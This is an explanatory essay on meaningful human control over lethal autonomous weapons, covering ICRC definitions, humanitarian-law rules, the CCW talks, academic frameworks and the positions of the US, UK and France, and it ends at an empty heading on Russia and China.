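# Meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons and the "Treaty Plus" approach

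## Autonomous weapons and the law that already applies to them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Diplomats usually call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. Governments have held formal talks about them in Geneva since 2014. Much of the discussion is about "meaningful human control", the idea that people must have enough knowledge, influence and time to direct an attack and answer for it. States disagree about what the phrase requires and what kind of rule should establish it. Some want a binding treaty and some prefer non-binding norms. An approach called Treaty Plus would use both, with a treaty for the core rules and non-binding texts for details that states can revise as technology changes.

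### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps to develop the law of war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (ICRC, 2025) describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user does not choose the particular object that the weapon will hit and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike. A later version of the definition (ICRC, 2026) includes the words "once activated", which makes clear that a weapon can count as autonomous even though a person always switches it on.

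The definition includes weapons that don't use artificial intelligence, such as a landmine that explodes when somebody steps on it. The ICRC calls such mines rudimentary autonomous weapons.

The definition does not cover a remotely piloted drone, however advanced its autopilot, as long as a pilot picks the target and releases the weapon. It also excludes a strike in which software spots a vehicle, an officer approves an attack on that vehicle, and the missile locks on and follows it, because a person chose that target at that time. Software that only recommends targets, which the ICRC calls a "decision support system", also falls outside the definition. A strike can fall outside the definition even if the person who approved it gave it little thought.

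The most familiar autonomous weapon is the gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles. When its radar detects an incoming missile, the gun aims and fires faster than a crew could. Armed forces have used such close-in weapons for years under the supervision of a human operator who can cancel or suspend the engagement.

A loitering munition that hunts radars gives its user less information about the attack in advance. It is a small explosive aircraft that circles over an area until its sensor picks up the emissions of an enemy radar, then dives on the source. At launch, the user knows the type of target and the area, but not which radar the munition will hit, when it will strike, or who will be nearby.

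Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that loses its radio link during an attack may or may not be an autonomous weapon, depending on what it does next. If the operator had already marked a particular truck and the drone keeps following it after jamming cuts the connection, the drone is locked on to a target that a person chose and is not an autonomous weapon. If the software instead starts searching for anything that looks like a military truck, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The same aircraft can do either, depending on its settings. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a commentary by a British advocacy group, includes reporting on munitions that search for targets, with a "fire, forget and find" capability that needed no data link to the operator.

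Most current use is more cautious than that. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars, warships and similar objects, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises nearly all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception. But the ICRC also says militaries are investing in swarms, mobile and offensive systems, and weapons for use against a wider range of targets, and it expects these restraints to weaken.

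### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has no rules specifically for autonomous weapons, but its rules apply to attacks with any weapon. They address people, and some of the duties fall expressly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. They also may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Whether a target is lawful often depends on circumstances. A warship is a military objective by its nature, whereas a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops is one only while it carries them. A target profile therefore works far better for warships than for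 such vehicles.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee when launching the attack. It includes no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Attacking an enemy radar may be proportionate in an empty desert but disproportionate beside a block of flats.

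The principle of precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if the target proves to be civilian or the harm looks excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. The ICRC infers that a commander may sometimes have to forgo an autonomous weapon if another weapon would serve the purpose and allow a person to intervene before the strike.

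Each of these rules requires a judgement about a target in its setting, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement before anyone knows which target it will be. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as beginning at activation. At that moment the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in its area of operation and at any time while it is active, allowing for changes the user could reasonably foresee. Nobody could do this for a weapon that roams a city for a week. It is possible only with tight limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

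The ICRC acknowledges that not every government reads the law this way. One could hold that an attack begins only when the sensor triggers the strike, or that everything a weapon does after activation is one attack. Several states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, maintain that a commander may measure military advantage against an attack "as a whole". Under the broader definition of an attack, a commander could therefore combine the advantage of unrelated strikes, which would give much more latitude. The ICRC accepts assessing strikes together when, for example, a group of loitering munitions attacks the radars of a single air-defence system in one concerted operation. It insists that strikes without such a connection must each be proportionate.

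### The weapons review

Humanitarian law also applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it, so it is not bound by Article 36, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. The ICRC regards such reviews as a critical tool for all states, including those that have not joined the protocol.

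To judge whether armed forces can use a weapon lawfully in its normal or expected circumstances, reviewers must be able to predict what it will do. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, already bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC argues that this ban covers opaque systems, since using one would be tantamount to "blind firing", and concludes that certain weapons built on machine learning would probably be unlawful by nature. This is a demanding reading of the law. A state could reply that it cannot explain each output of a neural network but has measured the system's error rate over thousands of trials, and that the law has never required more than this of a fuse or a guidance unit. The reply is weaker if the software keeps learning after the trials, because the weapon in the field is then no longer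 the one the reviewers tested.

For this reason, the ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again whenever a modification alters how it functions, including changes caused by machine learning. In September 2026, France and the United States both listed the review of modified systems among the issues still unresolved, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

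Another limit is that each state reviews its own weapons and applies its own understanding of the law, so careful lawyers in two countries could reach opposite conclusions about the same munition.

### Hard law, soft law and the Geneva convention

Article 36 is an example of hard law, meaning rules that legally bind states, such as treaties and their protocols. Soft law consists of norms that states or experts have agreed on but that are not legally binding, such as declarations, codes of conduct and expert manuals. A government that ignores a declaration may face political consequences, but it does not break the law by doing so.

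Soft law can restate binding law. In 2019 governments in Geneva adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which are soft law. One of them affirms that humanitarian law applies to all weapon systems. A state that acted otherwise would violate humanitarian law itself, even though the principles are not binding. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recount how an early chairman of the Geneva talks sorted states' proposals. Some states wanted a legally binding instrument, while others wanted something short of a treaty, such as a political declaration. Other proposals would only clarify what international law already requires.

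The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, a framework treaty. The convention itself contains the general provisions, and there are separate protocols on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, on mines and booby traps, on incendiary weapons, on blinding lasers and on explosive remnants of war. Governments can respond to a new weapon by adding a protocol without changing the rest of the treaty. Each protocol is hard law that binds only the states that consent to it.

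The parties decide by consensus, so a decision passes only if no party formally objects. The 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and India. The rule keeps the major military powers participating because they cannot be outvoted, but it also lets any of them block a treaty before negotiations start. In November 2026, opposition from several parties, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties gave their experts two more years to draft an instrument and left its legal force undecided.

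Those experts form the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, which the parties set up in 2016. It consists mostly of government delegations and is open to every party, and the ICRC and campaign groups also take part. It can make recommendations but not law. Its mandate for the years up to 2026 was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the nature of that instrument, which could be a treaty or a declaration (CCW, 2025). After thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Its chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then presented the report to the parties with a recommendation that they endorse the elements and decide what the group should do next. Even if endorsed, the elements would not be binding unless the parties adopted a protocol and states consented to it.

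The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft from December, covers systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" with no human operator intervening in those tasks. This description is close to the ICRC's but adds the verb "identify". A pressure mine reacts to weight and hardly identifies anything, so the draft arguably leaves out the crudest devices that the ICRC includes. Under the draft, a system still counts if an operator set the parameters of the target, and a weapon does not have to kill to be "lethal".

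### Whether the existing law is enough

No government in these talks disputes that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Russia told the September meeting that the law applies in full and called human control an important element in ensuring compliance. But it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, claimed that autonomy could reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement in the group's text create no legal standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control. The United States favoured voluntary norms and more work on how the existing rules apply.

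Most governments at the November conference, however, maintained that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, according to Jurist. Austria had warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" without clearer law.

The ICRC grounds its proposed limits in existing law and believes that a rigorous weapons review should already produce many of them, so it has to explain why a new treaty is needed. It argues that states draw different limits from the same rules, and that existing law does not resolve every humanitarian and ethical concern. Landmines are its best precedent. The rules of distinction and proportionality already applied to mines, but governments wrote specific rules for them in 1980 and tightened those rules in 1996, and most states banned anti-personnel mines outright in 1997. By then, though, mines had a long record of civilian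 casualties, and no comparable record exists for guns that shoot down missiles. The ICRC would rather not wait for such a record, and points to blinding lasers, which a CCW protocol prohibited in 1995 before any army had fielded them.

The disagreement is narrower than the speeches suggest, and harder to settle by compromise. Russia and Austria both say that humans must stay in control. Russia thinks the general duties of humanitarian law already secure this and that each state may work out the details. Austria wants governments to require human control in a written rule that binds every party to it.

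## What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of a dispute over British policy. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence had been less categorical in a 2011 doctrine note. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data "would be only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

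The advocacy group Article 36 put the two statements side by side in *Killer Robots* (2013). It welcomed the minister's promise but pointed out that it ruled out little, because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, and on a loose reading that puts every weapon under human control. The group wanted Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed minimum requirements for it. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, and the weapon's likely effects there. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the outcome.

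The words "over individual attacks" soon dropped out of the phrase. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people were taking it to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over individual attacks. These are different demands. An army can have excellent control over a weapon system, in the sense that it has tested and secured it, while nobody exercises any judgement about a given attack.

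### Moyes's key elements

Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, developed the idea in a background paper for the Geneva talks, Article 36 (2016). His first premise is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. His second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer signals them to, without any clear awareness of what is happening, is not exercising control in a substantial sense. The threshold between these extremes is a matter for negotiation, and "meaningful" is a placeholder for it.

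Moyes then proposes four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. For example, it should fail safely, and the people who use it should understand how it works. The user also needs accurate information about the outcome the commander wants, the technology and the place where it will operate. The user should know, for example, which objects will match the target profile by accident, and whether the warhead will scatter fragments over a wide radius or direct its force narrowly.

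The third element is timely human judgement and action. Someone has to decide to activate the weapon while the information is still current, and someone may need a way to stop it if it will operate for a long time. The final element is accountability, which Moyes extends beyond the commander to the organisations that produce and maintain the weapon and supply the intelligence.

Moyes's most useful claim is that predictability depends less on the weapon itself than on how the weapon interacts with its surroundings. In equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation therefore always mean less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's own purpose may change. The condition of equal complexity matters because a commander may understand a large stretch of open sea better than a small piece of land.

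The paper also explains why control should apply to individual attacks. An attack can include several strikes on several objects, but it needs some boundary in space, time or concept. If commanders made legal judgements only about whole operations, they could approve an operation as lawful overall even though some of its strikes were unlawful in themselves. Moyes fears that autonomous weapons will encourage armies to stretch the word "attack" to cover whole operations. As a safeguard, the paper proposes that a machine must not proceed from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. Moyes leaves states to decide how much information or time is enough for that judgement.

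The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Article 36 helped to found, later arranged similar material into three groups of components in its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019). The decision-making components are an understanding of the environment and the system, and enough time to deliberate. The technological components are features of the weapon, such as reliability and a means of intervening after activation. The operational components restrict the area and duration of use, the permissible targets, and the time between a person's legal assessment and the strike.

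According to the campaign, no single component is sufficient, and they often work together. For example, the crew of the American Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, has almost no time to deliberate about a particular missile. But Docherty (2020) concludes in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which answers common questions about the campaign's proposal, that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seem to be under meaningful human control. Both operate within tight parameters in fairly controlled environments, they target munitions rather than people, and an operator can override them. Strong operational limits apparently make up for weak deliberation, although the campaign gives no rule for how far they can do so.

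### Tracking and tracing

Officials can use lists like these to see what to look for, but not to understand why the components matter. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) use moral philosophy to ask what kind of control makes a person responsible for an outcome. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees that somebody outside needs help but cannot leave the house fails the first requirement, because he recognises a reason but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second, because those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to people and weapons together.

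They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would call off a strike because children had entered the building, the system must also hold fire. A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition, because the condition also covers circumstances the system has not yet faced. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error but was responding to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. A weapon with a similar fault could pass every trial in the desert and fail in a snowy village.

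The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They do not have to be in this position at the moment of the strike. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

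A weapon can meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. Suppose an army has a munition that finds and attacks armoured vehicles but confuses them with tractors in heavy rain. The programmers know about the fault but assume the commander will deal with it. The commander accepts responsibility for the attack but, for lack of training, believes the munition works in any weather. Tracing fails because no one both understands the munition and accepts responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case with this structure and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap. But if the commander happens to use the munition on a dry day, when it would spare any tractor that appeared, tracking holds for that mission.

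Tracing can also hold when tracking fails. For example, an officer might know that a munition cannot recognise a surrendering crew, accept that she will have to answer for the result, and launch it hoping that no crew will surrender. Tracking fails because the munition would attack a surrendering crew that she would want to spare.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. This case meets both of their conditions, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, however bad, and the commander fully understands the weapon. They accept this result because they regard meaningful human control as necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient. A lawyer therefore could not use the two conditions alone to test whether an attack is lawful. The conditions are more useful for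 showing whether there is someone to blame. People can also disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and so about whether a given weapon tracks them.

Some writers, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda has replied that NATO's existing targeting procedures can secure control at the planning stage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that a procedure is enough, because requiring commanders to assess a weapon does not make them able to do so. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to consider its range and accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that setting, its resistance to tampering, the training of its operators, and whether the staff could deactivate it immediately.

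Moral responsibility does not guarantee that a court can convict anybody either. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argued that an obligation of meaningful control would avoid the accountability gap. The law professor Rebecca Crootof disagrees. Her *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) describes a case in which a well-trained operator makes an informed decision to deploy a well-tested weapon, which then does something unforeseen and causes a serious violation. Investigators can identify who was in charge, but international criminal law requires wilful conduct and nobody acted wilfully. Crootof would deal with such cases through a system of "war torts", under which states would pay compensation. Her description of the criminal law seems right, and it limits what the fourth of Moyes's elements can achieve. Good control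 makes it easier to find the person who took the decision, but it does not establish that the person committed a crime.

### Control in design and control in use

Some control has to exist before anyone deploys the weapon. This control in design consists of the decisions engineers and buyers make about what the sensor can recognise, what the weapon does if it loses its radio link, what the operator's screen shows, and whether there is an abort command. Control in use consists of the decisions commanders and operators make about a particular attack, such as whether to use the weapon, over what area, for how long, and who will supervise it.

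Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, propose a treaty that makes this division, with separate parts on control in use, training, and control by design. The design part would require a weapon to give its operators understandable information about how it processes data and to explain why it proposes a particular target. Training would cover the weapon's known and likely limits. An operator who does not know those limits may trust the weapon too readily, even with a good display.

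Design alone is not enough for meaningful control. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares two archers. The expert senses the changing wind and fires during a lull, while the novice shoots rashly and lacks the skill to guide the arrow to the target. Only the expert has meaningful control, even if both use the same bow. Devitt adds that control over any projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and what may change in the meantime. An arrow arrives within seconds, but Israel's Harpy NG, a radar-hunting munition that Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, can search an area for up to nine hours.

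Users can only exercise the control that designers have left them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot, who has a duty to check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects the check and is later locked into a collision course, his responsibility stems from that earlier failure. Designers have a matching duty to make such checks reasonably easy. For a weapon, providing an abort command is a matter of design, while ensuring that someone has a working link and enough time to send the command is a matter of use. A reviewer who examines only the design may approve a weapon that nobody can stop in practice.

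In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that when weapons act too fast for anyone to intervene, humans should make the decision earlier. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set down what doctors should do once they can no longer decide for themselves. Before an operation, commanders would rehearse with the system in simulations slowed down enough for people to follow each decision, and would then authorise a defined set of future actions. This preserves time for deliberation, which people cannot speed up much. However, it only covers situations that the commanders foresaw. The medical comparison is also uncomfortable because commanders would be deciding about other people's bodies, not their own.

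### How much control, and for which weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. As they describe it, the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach requires commanders to exercise control only when they plan the attack, so it does not restrain a munition that then loiters for hours. A rule against any autonomy would forbid missile defences that almost nobody objects to. Requiring human supervision of every weapon would work for those defences but not for fast offensive weapons, because supervisors could not keep up with them.

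They identify three roles for the human, all of which the level of control must secure. The first is to act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. The second is to be someone who can be held criminally responsible. The third is to make decisions about people's lives, because respect for human dignity requires that a moral agent make them. They distinguish five possible levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

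| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Takes no part in choosing the target | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which one to attack |
| L3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack |
| L4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override or abort |
| L5 | Selects and attacks targets within goals set at activation | Takes no further part |

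"Bridge rules" would then connect weapons to levels. Each is an if-then statement about the mission, its setting and how the system works. For instance, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, L4 would be enough. Weapons that loiter, swarm or learn would generally need more control because they are harder to predict. L5 would be unacceptable unless the area and time were so restricted that the targeting decisions were in effect the operator's own.

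The most important part of the proposal is its default, which would require L1 or L2 for every weapon unless states had jointly agreed on an exception. The presentation *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021) contrasts this proposal with stating general criteria that control would have to meet for any weapon. Tracking and tracing are such criteria. The bridge rules are less elegant than these criteria, but an officer could apply them.

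Since a weapon counts as autonomous only at L4 and L5, the default in effect bans autonomous weapons, with negotiated exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider Britain's Brimstone missile a borderline case when it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. They would not exempt this mode, because the missile rather than the operator picks the target. An earlier version, they note, had only the autonomous mode and was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it modified so that people could select targets with a laser.

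Under the ICRC's approach, by contrast, a weapon that is neither unpredictable nor aimed at people is permissible within limits. If negotiations over a new weapon of this kind stalled, it would be prohibited under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default but allowed under the ICRC's rules. Prohibition by default is therefore safer, but a government that already owns such weapons is less likely to accept it, because it would need every other party's agreement to keep using them. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the prospect of exceptions for missile defences will reduce this resistance.

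Crootof worries about the opposite, that states might demand too much control. The "floor" in the title of Crootof's article is the existing law of distinction, proportionality and precaution, rather than a minimum quantity of control, and Crootof argues that no interpretation of meaningful human control should weaken that law. The article mainly criticizes a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, which demanded that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Few weapons in history would meet this standard, and Crootof quotes a reply from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that people have lacked perfect awareness of the target area "since at least the invention of the catapult".

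Crootof gives the example of a choice between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a human pilot. The bomber may offer more human control during the attack, but the munition may kill fewer bystanders and endanger fewer soldiers. A rule that forced the commander to send the bomber would sacrifice lives for the sake of control. This is a convincing objection to the academics' statement, but it has less force against Moyes, who accepts uncertainty about a weapon's effects and asks for human judgement over each attack. A standard tied to the existing rules is also a weaker floor than it looks, because those rules protect civilians less under the broad definition of an attack that some states favour.

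### Limits that a lawyer can check

A military lawyer who has to approve an attack can check an order for limits on targets, area, duration and scale more easily than they can judge whether control is "meaningful". The ICRC (2026) regards such limits as the way operators keep control and judgement. The governmental expert group's 2023 report, as summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, already called on states to set limits of this kind and to train operators. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) went further by proposing that targets be restricted to objects that are military by nature, such as warships.

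The table applies five such limits to a hypothetical munition that searches for and attacks radars. The answers are invented, and a different setting would need different ones.

| Limit | What the lawyer asks | An answer that might satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | What matches the target profile, including by accident? | The signal of one military radar model with no civilian use |
| Area | Where can it strike, and what else is there? | Five square kilometres of desert, surveyed that morning |
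| Duration | How long will the intelligence stay accurate? | Thirty minutes, after which the munition disarms itself |
| Number of strikes | How often can it strike before someone judges again? | Once |
| Ability to intervene | Who can stop it, and what happens if the link fails? | A named operator; loss of the link ends the mission |

A calculation shows how much the area matters. Suppose a munition searches for armoured vehicles in a region with *d* civilian look-alikes per square kilometre, such as tractors, and misidentifies each one it meets with probability *p*. Over an area of *A* square kilometres it meets *dA* look-alikes. The chance that it correctly ignores one of them is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it ignores them all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *dA* times. The chance of at least one false engagement is therefore

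1 − (1 − *p*)^(*dA*).

With an error rate of 1% (*p* = 0.01) and two look-alikes per square kilometre (*d* = 2), the same munition running the same software has about a 2% chance of a false engagement over one square kilometre, 18% over 10 and 87% over 100. To bring the risk over 100 square kilometres back down to 2%, engineers would have to reduce the error rate to about one in 10,000. The commander could achieve the same risk by limiting the munition to one square kilometre.

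Time has a similar effect if traffic passes through the area. If one new look-alike enters each square kilometre every hour, a munition that patrols one square kilometre for nine hours will meet eleven look-alikes instead of two, and the chance of a false engagement will rise from 2% to about 10%.

All these figures are assumed. The formula also assumes that the munition examines every look-alike, that it does not find and strike a true target first, and that its errors are independent. If it strikes a real armoured vehicle early on, it is destroyed and no longer threatens the remaining tractors. The independence assumption is more doubtful. A munition that mistakes one tractor for a tank because of its shape will probably make the same mistake with other tractors of that model. Clustered errors make a mission less likely to include any false engagement, but a weapon with many shots may then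 hit one tractor after another, which is a reason to limit the number of strikes as well as the area.

The lawyer cannot tell from the result whether the attack is lawful, since no rule sets a maximum percentage. But the result does show that an error rate from a test range is not much use by itself. A state that defends an opaque weapon by citing thousands of successful trials has supplied only *p*. The lawyer also needs the density of civilian objects, the area and the time, which depend on the particular attack.

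### Is the phrase too vague?

At a 2015 expert meeting in Geneva, several states assessed meaningful human control as "too vague, subjective and unclear", according to the chairman's report, which Crootof quotes. Moyes correctly answers that any alternative adjective, such as "appropriate" or "effective", would be just as vague until states agreed on what it required, but this does little to defend the phrase itself.

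A better defence is that many laws use such terms. The proportionality rule depends on the word "excessive", and Article 36 observed in 2013 that there is no way of explaining where the tipping point lies, yet states have bound themselves to the rule. National courts decide every day whether a driver or a doctor took "reasonable" care, without a complete list of what reasonable people do. Crootof adds two examples from weapons law, the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on those that cause unnecessary suffering. Both settle the extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement in between. For instance, when campaigners argued that anti-personnel mines were inherently indiscriminate, the United States replied that mines which deactivate themselves were not.

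Crootof even sees the phrase's vagueness as an advantage, because governments often find it easier to agree on a principle before working out its content, and because a flexible term can adapt to new technology. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly argue that the phrase has a "constructive ambiguity" that has helped keep states with different positions in the discussion.

The comparison with proportionality has several weaknesses. Under the proportionality rule, a commander must weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage, so a lawyer knows what evidence to collect. The term "meaningful human control" does not specify a quantity or anything to compare it with. Moyes's elements and the campaign's components partly fill this gap, but they are proposals by advocacy groups that states have not adopted as a definition.

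Much of the clarity of "reasonable" also comes from courts, which have applied it in many published cases. Nothing comparable exists for decisions about autonomous weapons. Article 36 complained that Britain publishes neither its weapons reviews nor its rules of engagement. Docherty expects judgments, commentaries and government positions to make the meaning of "meaningful human control" clearer, and points out that international law already relies on standards such as "effective control" and "overall control". Those two are not an encouraging precedent, because they are rival tests for when a state is responsible for an armed group that it supports. The International Court of Justice adopted the first in 1986, and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred the second in 1999.

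The greatest difficulty is that a weapon's designers have to know years in advance what to build. A court can decide after an accident whether a driver was careful enough, and an investigator can assess a commander's judgement of proportionality in much the same way. Designers can include an abort command, a time limit or a maximum search area only if someone has specified them. Meaningful human control is therefore no vaguer as a general principle than much of the law that armed forces already follow, but it is too vague for engineers to use without numbers.

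## "Meaningful", "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" control compared

None of the official formulas for human control contains such numbers. They differ in who must exercise control, at what stage and over what, and in whether they set a minimum level of control that a weapon can fail to meet. Campaigners and many governments use "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Britain "context-appropriate human involvement". France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous weapons. The Geneva expert group worked for more than a year with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Sweden said this phrase was already a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control", according to an automatic transcript of the group's final session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts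 on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

| Formula | Who | At what stage | Over what | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, in Moyes's version | The commander or operator | Before each attack, and sometimes during it | Individual attacks | A new human judgement for each attack |
| United States | Commanders and operators | Mainly design, approval and launch | The use of force | No fixed level |
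| Britain | People who remain responsible and accountable | Across the weapon's life cycle | Weapons with autonomous functions | Whatever involvement suits the context |
| France | A responsible chain of command | From programming to use | The weapon's operating framework and effects | Some human control and a chain of command |
| Expert group, December 2025 draft | A responsible chain of command | Across the life cycle | The weapon's use and effects | Effects that people can anticipate and limit |
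| Russia | Left to each state | Left to each state | The functioning of the weapon | Existing law only |
| China, 2022 paper | Human beings | At any time during use | The weapon | Excludes weapons that combine five features |

None of these formulas is binding international law. A weapon that does not meet one of them is unlawful only if it also breaks an existing rule, or if states write the formula into a treaty.

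### The American directive

The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version required designers to build autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The United States deliberately chose "judgment" over "control". Its 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks described an operator who controls every function of a weapon but exercises hardly any judgement, pressing the button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike. Moyes starts from almost the same case and concludes that a person must judge each attack. The United States concludes that the right amount of judgement varies with the weapon and the setting, and that a person may exercise enough of it before launch.

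The directive required more than the phrase suggests. A weapon had to complete its engagements within a time and area that matched the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or prompt an operator for further input. Senior officials had to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Ship guns and similar supervised defences were exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense could waive the approval if the military need was urgent. The directive did not ban any category of autonomous weapon, and only officials within the department seeking the weapon decided whether a level of judgement was appropriate.

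At the September 2026 session, the American delegation said that control and human judgment are components of compliance with humanitarian law but "should not be legal rules or standards". According to the United Nations transcript, it added that weapons have contained automated measures of control for decades. On this view, software that keeps a munition inside a set area is a form of control because it carries out a decision a person made earlier.

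### Britain and France

The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), an analysis of European positions published at West Point, treats Britain's formula as nearly equivalent to the American one. But Britain also uses the campaigners' phrase, saying that the human involvement must result in "meaningful human control", enough to satisfy its policies, its ethical principles and humanitarian law.

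The British government told the UN Secretary-General that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It defines them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. The promise is weaker than it sounds because the definition depends on what counts as context-appropriate. If the government judges that the human involvement in a new munition suits its context, the munition is not fully autonomous, even if it finds and attacks targets by itself for hours. Article 36 raised the same objection to the minister's 2013 promise.

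According to the Lieber Institute's description of the French submission, France argues that states should prohibit "fully autonomous lethal weapons systems", which operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. "Partially autonomous" systems may be lawful if policies and measures across their life cycle secure sufficient human control. Unlike the American directive, the French position includes an outright ban, but the ban covers very little because few armies want a weapon that operates outside all human control. A radar-hunting munition that chooses its own target would count as partially autonomous as long as officers had set its mission.

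In September the French delegation explained further what "sufficient" means: commanders must reasonably be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, direct them against a specific military objective and limit incidental damage. Control may be direct or indirect, and may take place during development as well as deployment. France said the particular restrictions on a weapon depend on context and are "not always all necessary", in the UN interpreter's words.

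### Russia and China

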